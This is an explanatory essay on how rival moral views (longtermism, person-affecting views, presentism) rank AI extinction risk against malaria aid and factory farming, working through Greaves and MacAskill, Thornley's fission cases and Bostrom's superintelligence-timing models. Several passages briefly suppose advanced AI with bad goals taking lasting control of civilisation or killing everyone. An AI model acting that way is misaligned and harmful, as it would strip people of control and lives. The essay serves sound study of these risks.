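# How Rival Moral Views Rank AI Risk Against Other Causes

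## Why does AI risk rank first on a simple expected-value view?

Cause prioritisation means comparing social problems by how much good an extra dollar, or an extra person's work, would do on each. Foundations do this when they divide a budget, and some people do it when they choose a career. One of these problems is AI risk, the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably bad and lasting outcome. AI safety work, which aims to lower that chance, competes for money and talent with efforts against malaria, poverty and the suffering of farmed animals. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still rank these causes in opposite orders, because they disagree about what makes an outcome better or an action right.

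### What a ranking compares

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Neglect matters because later money usually achieves less than earlier money. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator that concentrates on health programmes in poor countries, gives an invented example. A charity spends its first $1 million on mosquito nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 for each life saved, and its next $2 million where malaria is rarer, at $8,000. The average cost is about $6,700 for each life saved, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

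A top ranking applies to the next dollar at today's level of spending, and enough new money could overturn it. The best-known philosophical case for putting AI and similar risks first is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). It defends strong longtermism, the thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether the thesis would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney use "minimal" longtermism for the view that the standard arguments establish, and leave open whether a much larger shift of resources would be right.

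The causes usually compared fall into three groups: global health and poverty, factory farming, and catastrophic risks such as those from AI and engineered pandemics. Global health and poverty receives by far the most money, with a little under $200 billion a year in overseas aid by 80,000 Hours' count. Philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year against factory farming, which 80,000 Hours estimates kills around a trillion animals annually. Some campaigns against it have succeeded cheaply, such as a drive for cage-free eggs that cost about $85 million over ten years and kept roughly a billion hens out of cages. But comparing hens with humans requires a judgment about how much an animal's suffering counts, so Greaves and MacAskill leave animals aside and use malaria nets as their benchmark. 80,000 Hours ranks the risks from advanced AI first, and estimates that about 1,000 people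 work on the alignment and control of AI systems (getting them to do what people intend, and containing them if they don't).

### The premises

They compare a generous estimate of the good that money can do soon with a cautious estimate of the good it can do for the far future. The comparison depends on three moral premises and two factual ones.

The expected-value case starts from impartiality, the view that a life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley write in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. If well-being lost even 1% of its weight with each year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, but reply that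 almost all moral philosophers reject it. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of specialists on discounting sided with the philosophers.

Next is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total. Extra happy lives then add value, just as improvements to existing lives do, and preventing extinction secures the lives of everyone who would have followed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, stages a dispute about this between two versions of himself. In Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*, the utilitarian speaker describes three worlds:

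- World A has 5 billion people with lives worth 8 out of 10.
- World B has 5 billion people at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7.
- World C has 10 billion people at 8.

B looks better than A, since half its people are better off and the other half, who don't exist in A, have good lives. C looks better than B, since some people lose a little and others gain a lot. So C should be better than A, and the only difference between them is that C has twice as many people.

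The other speaker replies with the good point that if quantity is what counts, a world of a billion billion people in agony, plus enough people whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world of a billion billion flourishing people. Karnofsky's dialogue leaves both speakers with something hard to accept. With $1 billion to spend and only these arguments to go on, Karnofsky would put a chunk of it into reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential), but probably not the majority.

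The last moral premise is that, under uncertainty, we should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On this rule, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 10,000 lives is worth exactly as much as saving one life for certain. The rule lets us compare a malaria programme, which will almost surely save some children, with a research programme that will most likely change nothing. Greaves and MacAskill admit that following it may be a mistake when probabilities are tiny.

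If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years (10,000 centuries), as a typical mammal species does, then at 10 billion lives a century there are 100 trillion lives to come. This is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Their main estimate is ten billion times larger because it allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. Even a 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve these estimates, whereas a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years would multiply the restricted one by about a hundred.

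A large future matters to the argument only if people can affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Extinction is an exception because humanity cannot re-evolve. Greaves and MacAskill call such conditions "persistent states", which the world is very unlikely to leave once it has entered them. Another example is a civilisation under the lasting control of an AI with bad goals, or of a dictator who rules through AI. Shifting the odds between two such states before the world enters either has a lasting effect.

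### The reference case

Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.99%, a reduction of 1 in 10,000, and that the same amount spent on proven aid saves 200,000 lives at $5,000 each. Both figures are assumptions, and the risk reduction is far less certain than the number of lives saved.

For the 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk is worth 800,000 expected lives, four times as many as aid saves, at $1,250 a life. (This simple count ignores, among other things, how many years of life each person would gain.) If the 100 trillion future lives are also counted, the same reduction is worth 10 billion expected lives, 50,000 times as many as aid saves, at ten cents a life.

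When future lives are counted, the margin is so wide that only enormous errors in the inputs would reverse the ranking. Greaves and MacAskill suppose a reduction in risk ten times smaller than the stipulated one, and the cost per life saved rises only to a dollar. Aid would save as many lives if $1 billion cut the risk by only two in a billion. If future lives are left out, the lead is much smaller, and the tenfold smaller reduction puts aid ahead, with 200,000 lives saved against 80,000 from reducing AI risk.

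### Where the numbers come from

Substantial evidence supports the estimated cost of saving a life through aid. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These figures cover grants from 2022 to 2024 and are rounded up to the nearest $500. GiveWell expects costs to rise as funding grows, so $5,000 per life is a reasonable estimate for spending $1 billion, though perhaps slightly low. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million in funding for that year and an expected 86,000 lives saved, counting only grants aimed mainly at reducing deaths.

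Nothing similar exists for AI. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their resources, have tried to estimate the cost of reducing existential risk by a "basis point", or 0.01 percentage points, the same reduction as in the reference case. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere 2026), a post written some years before it was published, rules out randomised trials as impossible because there is only one world to test on. It instead guesses how much good the whole AI safety community has done and estimates a newcomer's contribution in proportion. This produces a cost of between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. The stipulated $1 billion is near the expensive end of that range, but a range this wide mostly reflects how little is known about the cost.

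Estimates of the value of an extra worker have the same problem. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%, but says that nobody has measured this. Depending on that assumption, a field of roughly 1,100 people might be lowering the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points or by 0.03 percentage points. The post is a weak source for forecasts, because a member of the forecasting group it cites pointed out two errors, and Hazem now offers the calculation only as an illustration. A more worrying objection appears in the comments, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, argues that the hard part is making sure one's effect is positive at all. Another commenter thinks that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development.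 If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a project that accidentally raises the risk by 1 in 10,000 loses 10 billion expected lives.

Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they count these numbers among the weakest points in their case. Their own figure comes from two deliberately low guesses. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, where surveys of experts suggest 1% to 10%, and a 1% chance that $1 billion of careful spending would avert it. Together, these give a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They reply to sceptics that only very pessimistic assumptions would favour bed nets. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, for example, bed nets would do more good if the risk were only 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, a combination they find unreasonable. That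 seems a fair reply to someone who merely wants lower numbers, but it does less to answer the worry that the spending might have a negative effect.

### Disputes over fact and disputes over value

Some critics dispute the factual premises rather than the moral ones. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, grants that long-term effects may have mattered most in a few decisions, such as the American survey that tracked dangerous asteroids for about $70 million, but thinks such cases are rare. Lasting effects are harder to produce than people expect. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant difference in population or poverty between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Even when an action might have lasting effects, people often know so little about whether they would be good or bad that the possible benefits and harms largely cancel in the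 expected value. People also choose among the few options they know of, so an excellent option that nobody has thought of doesn't help them.

A second paper, Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), accepts the total view but disputes the multiplication. Thorstad points out that escaping one danger does not secure the whole future, because other dangers recur. In the reference case, if a 10% risk of extinction returned every century, a humanity that survived this one could expect about ten centuries in all. That reduces the lives at stake from 100 trillion to 100 billion and raises the cost of AI safety work from ten cents to about $100 a life. AI still beats aid fifty to one on these figures, so the correction removes most of its lead without changing the ranking. The correction matters more when the starting numbers are less favourable. In Thorstad's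 main example, a $250 billion programme against pandemics, it leaves several estimates well behind ordinary health aid. A defender can restore the larger figure by supposing that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which is another factual claim that needs support.

Moral objections are a different matter, because they would stand even if AI safety work bought exactly what the reference case stipulates. They differ in the premise they reject:

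- Against impartiality: views that discount later lives, or that give people who are suffering or wronged today a prior claim.
- Against the total view: person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone; suffering-focused views, which put reducing suffering ahead of creating happiness; views on which the absence of future generations is no loss in itself; and prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
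- Against maximising expected value: aversion to risk or to unknown probabilities, and the practice of treating very small probabilities as zero.
- Against adding up benefits across people, which the total view takes for granted: contractualism, the theory that an act is right if one can justify it to each person affected, one by one, and objections to exposing people to danger without their consent.

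## Does AI risk still rank high if only people alive today count?

Nearly all the value in the reference case belongs to people who do not exist yet, and many people doubt that anyone has a duty to bring them into existence. Person-affecting views formalize this doubt by holding that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. They usually add that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, so a world in which some happy person never comes to exist is no worse in that respect. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this attitude: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

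Thornley rejects person-affecting views but illustrates their appeal with an example. A donor can spend $4,500 either to save a child from malaria, giving the child another 70 years of life, or to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If 100 quadrillion good lives would follow survival, the second option is worth ten lives in expectation, or 700 years of life compared with the child's 70. The natural reply is that the child exists and the other ten people don't. On a person-affecting view, nobody ever has to create new people instead of helping those who are suffering now.

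The strictest person-affecting views leave some people out of the count. Presentism counts only people who are alive when we choose. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, illustrates the difference with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. A presentist cannot count its victims, but a necessitarian can if they would have existed whatever we chose. Thornley also describes "soft" versions, which permit us to create good lives even if existing people end up somewhat worse off, but never require it. A donor with a soft view may put AI first for the sake of future generations, but has no duty to.

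Both strict views exclude the 100 trillion future lives from the reference case. Extinction would still be a catastrophe because it would kill 8 billion people, but on these views it would be no worse than 8 billion premature deaths.

### Lives, years and dates

In the reference case, AI safety work saves four times as many present lives as aid for the same money. But malaria programmes mostly save small children, who have about 60 years ahead of them, while the average person alive today has about 40. Counting years of life instead of lives reduces the advantage of AI safety work from four times to about 2.7 times. A year of life then costs about $31 through AI safety work and about $83 through aid.

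| What counts | AI safety work, as stipulated | AI safety work, effect ten times smaller | Proven aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lives, present and future | 10 billion | 1 billion | 200,000 |
| Lives of people alive now | 800,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Years of life for people alive now | 32 million | 3.2 million | 12 million |

If safety research reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as assumed, aid saves almost four times as many years of life. The two tie if $1 billion of safety research cuts the risk from 10% to about 9.996% instead of 9.99%. Nobody can estimate the effect of safety research that precisely, so on a strict view these figures are not enough to determine which cause comes first.

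As Lewis points out, a presentist also has less reason to prevent a disaster in ten years than one this year, because some of the people who count will have died by then, and their replacements don't count. If the years people have left are spread evenly from 0 to 80, a catastrophe 20 years away would cost those alive now an average of 22.5 years each, and AI's lead over aid would shrink to 18 million years of life against 12 million. If the catastrophe were 31 years away, the two would be level. So a presentist who expects dangerous AI within a decade has a much stronger reason to work on it than one who expects it in the 2060s.

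AI safety's lead would also shrink as spending on it grew. If each doubling of that spending buys the same reduction in risk, the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Aid would do as much good per dollar once that total had grown about 2.7-fold, assuming aid could still save a life for $5,000. Campaigns for farmed hens do worst of all under presentism. Farmed chickens live for two years at most, and a cage-free reform mostly helps flocks that have not hatched when the donor gives, so hardly any of the animals it helps would count.

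Most people care about their grandchildren, and extending concern modestly beyond people alive today changes the result a good deal. If everyone who lives in the next 150 years counts, and the population holds steady at 10 billion, immediate extinction would eliminate 1.5 trillion years of life. A 1 in 10,000 cut in the risk would save 150 million of those years, over 12 times as many as aid does. Even the tenfold smaller effect would put AI slightly ahead, at 15 million against 12 million. This argument doesn't depend on space settlement or a million-year future, but the spending must still reduce the risk on balance.

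### Why estimates differ so widely

Lewis made one of the first careful estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk on a person-affecting view. The calculation starts with 7.6 billion people of average age 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. (This is a little low, since people who have already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.) Lewis assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that lowers it to 0.99%. Each year of the programme then saves about 330,000 years of life, at roughly $3,000 each. When Lewis varies the inputs, pessimistic combinations raise the average cost to $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

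That is about a hundred times the cost of saving a year of life through aid. Lewis concludes that reducing existential risk is probably not the best buy on a person-affecting view, though its cost compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care. Lewis also thinks we should be suspicious if it were the best buy, since it would be an odd coincidence for one cause to rank first under such different moral assumptions.

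Other estimates were far lower. One commenter on Lewis's post had calculated $125 per life, assuming that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone within 50 years and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Another commenter had helped build a model that gave about £2 per year of healthy life, but thought in retrospect that the figure should be at least 10 to 100 times higher. Later estimates of a few hundred dollars per life use much the same method.

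The $125 estimate per year of life is nearly a thousand times lower than Lewis's because it assumes a risk ten times higher and a single payment of $1 billion, whereas Lewis's programme costs $1 billion in every year of the century. The higher risk looks reasonable for AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which found median estimates of existential risk from AI of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The single payment is harder to judge, because a research result can protect people for decades, while monitoring for new diseases helps only as long as it is funded. Lewis took the figure for how much risk the money removes from a paper on biological risks, so it may be too pessimistic for AI, but neither estimate bases this figure on a measured effect. Some of the lowest cost estimates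 also rely on the price that a funder hopes to pay for a given reduction in risk, which is not evidence that any project can achieve the reduction at that price.

Lewis's calculation leaves out lesser disasters, such as an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people. Another commenter noted that work against extinction also prevents these. They are more probable than extinction, and the commenter guessed that including them could make the work ten times more valuable. On a strict view, 7 billion deaths are almost as bad as 8 billion, so including lesser disasters matters more than it does on the total view.

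### What a government would pay

Governments routinely put a price on small reductions in their citizens' risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's method to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% a decade. That would give an American alive today roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

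Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and, in their judgment, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Cost-benefit analysis values these lives by how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and the US Department of Transportation's figures run from $7 million to $16.5 million per life. At the lowest figure, and after discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the package is worth $646 billion. Americans alive today receive about $517 billion of that, so the benefits exceed the cost even if nobody else counts. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

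The argument depends mostly on the estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend that figure, Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That seems plausible, but nobody can check it. The package also mostly targets disease, with biosecurity taking more than 90% of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs and AI safety and governance getting at most $10 billion. The argument is therefore good evidence that the United States spends too little on preventing catastrophes in general, but weaker evidence about AI.

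Jones reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone, with an economic model of someone who places no value on future generations and must divide income between consumption and safety. In the best division, the amount spent on safety, as a fraction of the amount consumed, equals the product of three numbers:

- the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%
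- the size of the risk
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%. Jones's main calculation assumes a 1% risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and assumes that spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the best share averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of them. In 33% of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was too low or the money achieved too little. It would also be zero if spending were five times less effective than in the main calculation. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1% of American national income, more than $310 billion a year.

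Neither calculation shows that AI safety beats malaria nets. Both use what Americans will pay to protect themselves as the benchmark, and *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* warns against comparing the $10 million that an American life is worth on this method with the $5,000 it costs to save a life through GiveWell's charities. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. If we count people everywhere, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk saves 5 million lives at $80,000 each. A 0.5-point cut saves lives at $16,000 each, still about three times the cost through GiveWell's charities. A government with a special duty to its own citizens can therefore have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes, while a donor who counts everyone alive equally gives the next dollar to fighting malaria.

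Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should settle for this kind of policy in politics, because voters would reject the sacrifices that concern for trillions of future people could require. They think it would lower existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would. It would mainly neglect refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. On a strict person-affecting view, such refuges have almost no value, since they would save very few of the people alive today.

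### Who will exist whatever we choose?

Necessitarianism and presentism count nearly the same people if small events can change who is born, although necessitarianism seems to count many more. Which child a couple has depends on the moment of conception, so a small change to anyone's day can lead to a different child. A $1 billion research programme alters the schedules of thousands of people, who affect others in turn, and before long different children are conceived than would otherwise have been. Almost everyone conceived after that will exist only because of the choice we made. A necessitarian who accepts this is left with people already alive or conceived, and long-lived animals such as dogs.

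When a commenter raised this point, Lewis replied that people with person-affecting sympathies usually look for a way around it, because they don't want to conclude that planting a bomb is harmless if the timer is long enough. One way is to match people by something other than identity. Suppose we can create either a healthy person with a splendid life or a different, sick person with a life barely worth living. If we match people only by identity, neither choice is worse for anyone. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* instead pairs people with counterparts across possible populations, so the sick person's low welfare counts as a loss compared with the healthy person's. Pairing does not restore the astronomical stakes of extinction, because extinction leaves nobody to pair future people with. But if there will be future people either way, pairing gives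 weight to how good their lives are, and so to other ways AI might shape the future.

Without some such repair, the strict views have trouble with ordinary policy. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* argues that presentism would lead governments to underinvest in projects that would help kindergarteners, hikers or people on flood plains some years from now. That exaggerates the problem for hikers and people on flood plains, most of whom are alive when the planning starts, but it is right about the kindergarteners.

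In a harsher case that Thornley reports, everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person accepts the small pain of scratching a finger. On the stricter versions of the view, that person must not scratch. Because no one dies early, the case isolates what these versions imply about the loss of future generations.

### When one person becomes two

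Thornley's main argument uses an old thought experiment about personal identity. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. Without the operation, her life is worth 80. With it, her life beforehand is worth 70, and then two people with all her memories and character, Lefty and Righty, have lives worth 100 each. Defenders of person-affecting views have to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose good lives give us no reason to operate.

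If both are extra, only Anna's own score counts, and 70 is less than 80, so the operation is wrong on a strict view. Yet the operation seems good for Anna. If one half of her brain had perished and only Lefty had survived, we would say that she had survived and gained, and a second survivor hardly makes that a loss. Treating just one of the two as extra would be arbitrary, because they can be alike in every relevant way.

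Perhaps Lefty and Righty should each count for half. Thornley tests this with two other operations. The first gives Anna 10 beforehand, Lefty 90 and Righty 10. This is better for Anna than no operation, which leaves her at 80, because her 10 and Lefty's 90 already total 100. The second also gives Anna 10 beforehand, but gives Lefty and Righty 60 each. It is fairer than the first and better in total, so it is better still for Anna. But at half weight the second operation scores only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so the view recommends no operation, against the interests of the person it was meant to protect.

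The remaining option is to count both in full, which brings back the conclusions that people adopt person-affecting views to avoid. If surgeons could split each person at the start of life into enough people with lives barely worth living, we would have to do it, because their total wellbeing would exceed that of one wonderful life. If humans reproduced by splitting, the present generation would have to give up almost everything good in life for a less than one-in-a-million chance of a long future. Thornley concludes that person-affecting views either stop serving the people they are about or share the problems of the total view, and have further problems of their own.

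A commenter on Thornley's summary of the paper, who was sympathetic to person-affecting views, replied that mass splitting is worse for nobody and resembles exchanging a wonderful life of normal length for an immensely long one that is barely worth living. If that exchange seems bad, the commenter argued, the problem is with adding up welfare within a life, which is separate from whose welfare counts. The commenter also suggested counting only the best-off survivor of a split. Anna's first alternative operation then scores 100, no operation 80 and the second 70, which gives a sensible choice without any need to multiply people. But the rule can ignore a second survivor whose life goes much less well, and the commenter left open what to do about survivors who suffer.

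Thornley anticipates part of this reply. A different way of adding up welfare might make person-affecting views defensible, but a defender of future people could adopt it too, so it gives no reason to prefer one side. Thornley admits to having no further arguments on whether a sacrifice for one's own future copies is as implausible as a sacrifice for strangers. The commenter relied mainly on the conviction that it is bad to add even one person at the expense of those who will exist anyway, not on avoiding vast populations of poor lives. The fission cases do little to weaken that conviction.

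The puzzle would matter in practice if people could one day copy their minds onto computers. If every copy counted as fully as its original, people alive today might have astronomically many copies, and a presentist would have to take the far future seriously. If only the best-off copy counted, the number of copies alone would not make the far future matter to a presentist, though AI that greatly lengthened existing lives still could.

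In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson proves a series of results showing that any moral theory that reliably avoids giving priority to the far future has severe theoretical drawbacks. Wilkinson suspects that these are worse than the drawbacks of accepting longtermism, and suggests that its opponents would do better to dispute its factual claims.

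## Could concern for people alive today favour building superintelligence sooner?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might learn to prevent most of those deaths. Anyone who counts only people alive today therefore has a reason to want it sooner, because about 62 million people die during each year spent making it safer. They also have a reason for caution, because a badly made superintelligence could kill all 8 billion people alive today.

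The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. But his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only existing people and finds that the best delay is usually short.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once.

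Launching raises life expectancy whenever the chance of success times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any extinction risk below about 97%. Bostrom also gives a general formula. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better for existing people, on average, if the risk is below

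1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life afterwards is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence only extends people's remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit falls to 33%, which is still well above AI researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10%. Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette, because people who refuse the surgery will die anyway.

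### How long to wait

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying at the old rate. It pays to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). At that pace the stopping point is a risk of about 19%. One more year of research would then take about two percentage points off the risk. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

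If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait eight months when the starting risk is 20% and 9.4 years when it is 50%. When the starting risk is 10%, as in the reference case, it is already low enough that the best choice is to launch at once. Waiting is worthwhile at 10% only if research cuts the risk by about a fifth every year. Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does too because the work is soon done.

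Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table shows how long it is best to wait if the starting risk is 50%, and each column keeps the assumptions of the columns before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | Later years count 3% less per year | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth less in a long life | Risk left at launch (last model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
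| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

Giving less weight to later years makes a long life count for less, which favours waiting, unless life after the launch is so much better that impatience favours speed. The last refinement reflects a common reluctance to gamble with one's life. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The best waiting time is fairly stable when safety research makes good progress, but it depends heavily on the weight given to later years when research makes almost none.

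Safety progress is unlikely to be steady, however, because researchers can study only weaker predecessors until superintelligence is possible and can then test the real system. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls by 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows to 5% or 10% and finally to 2%. The main result depends on these rates, which are guesses. If superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause between having the system and deploying it is nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If someone could also speed up those first five years, the best plan at either risk would be to reach the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because a month of safety work achieves more once the real system exists.

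The best length for a pause also depends on what happens during it. When nobody knows how risky the system is, tests help, because the launch can come early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario with tests, the average pause rises from 1.5 to 3 years and the average risk at launch falls from 15% to 11.5%. Better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might be best, since most people alive today could expect to see it. A shorter pause would be better if the world became more dangerous, for instance if weaker AI helped people make biological weapons.

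### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. No one controls when superintelligence is built, and a badly run pause could make things worse. It might move the work to militaries or less careful countries, or become permanent. It might also let computing power build up, making progress dangerously fast once the pause ended. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which a leading developer uses up its own head start, since it ends when a rival catches up. At present, though, such a pause could last only a few months.

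The analysis leaves out future generations and questions that Bostrom calls "arcane", such as whether digital minds have moral status. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, Bostrom declined to argue that the person-affecting view is correct. Bostrom said it may be one part of a more plausible, complicated view, and wanted to know what that part implies. Bostrom also finds that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait.

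### Would people take the bet?

Several critics doubt that the calculation describes what living people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström predicts that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and would think it mad to be asked. Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores their preferences, including the wish that humanity should continue, and never mentions consent. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people who want more time for their grandchildren also want less delay for their grandparents, but this does not address the wish that humanity should continue.

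Another critic on LessWrong started from Bostrom's remark that the risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. The critic imagined killing a random 97% of people today and giving the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The go/no-go model gives this the same score as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

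Bostrom replied that the model shows only which choice raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to continue, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. This explains why the lottery seems worse than the gamble, but it doesn't answer the point about survival. A little concern for later generations also changes the best launch date a good deal. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, that would move the best launch date in the basic model from nine years away to nearly twenty, and cut the remaining risk from 19% to 6%.

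Others questioned the 1,400-year figure, and one called it arbitrary, pointing out that Bostrom could have picked a million. In the timing model, though, a million years would shorten the nine-year wait by only a few months. It matters more whether superintelligence greatly extends everyone's life. If it adds only 20 years, the best wait in the same case is nearly 20 years. Commenters also asked why Bostrom gives no probability that ordinary medical research will extend life first, and why the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as lasting servitude under whoever controls the AI.

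The 40-year figure is a weaker point than the 1,400. To get an average of 40 years from a constant death rate, the model assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. The real toll is 62 million, less than 0.8% of the world's population, so the model overstates deaths in the first years of waiting about threefold. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the real death rate lowers the risk at which waiting should end from 19% to about 6%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait grows from nine years to roughly twenty. The true figure is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Existing people still lose something by waiting, but correcting the death rate makes pauses of a decade or more much easier to defend.

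### Riches or longer life

Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) describes a similar trade-off using a model of economic growth. In the model, AI raises incomes every year it runs but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. A planner decides how long to run it before switching it off and keeping the gains.

Suppose growth is 10% a year and the risk that everyone dies is 1% a year. The planner should go on until a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year, because another 10% of income is then worth no more than avoiding a 1% chance of losing everything. If a year of life starts out worth six times yearly consumption, and each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, that point comes after 40 years. People are then about fifty times richer, but there was a one in three chance that they would all die on the way. The planner stops much sooner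 if extra income loses its value faster. Under another standard assumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), the planner stops after four and a half years, with incomes up by about 57% and a total risk of 4%.

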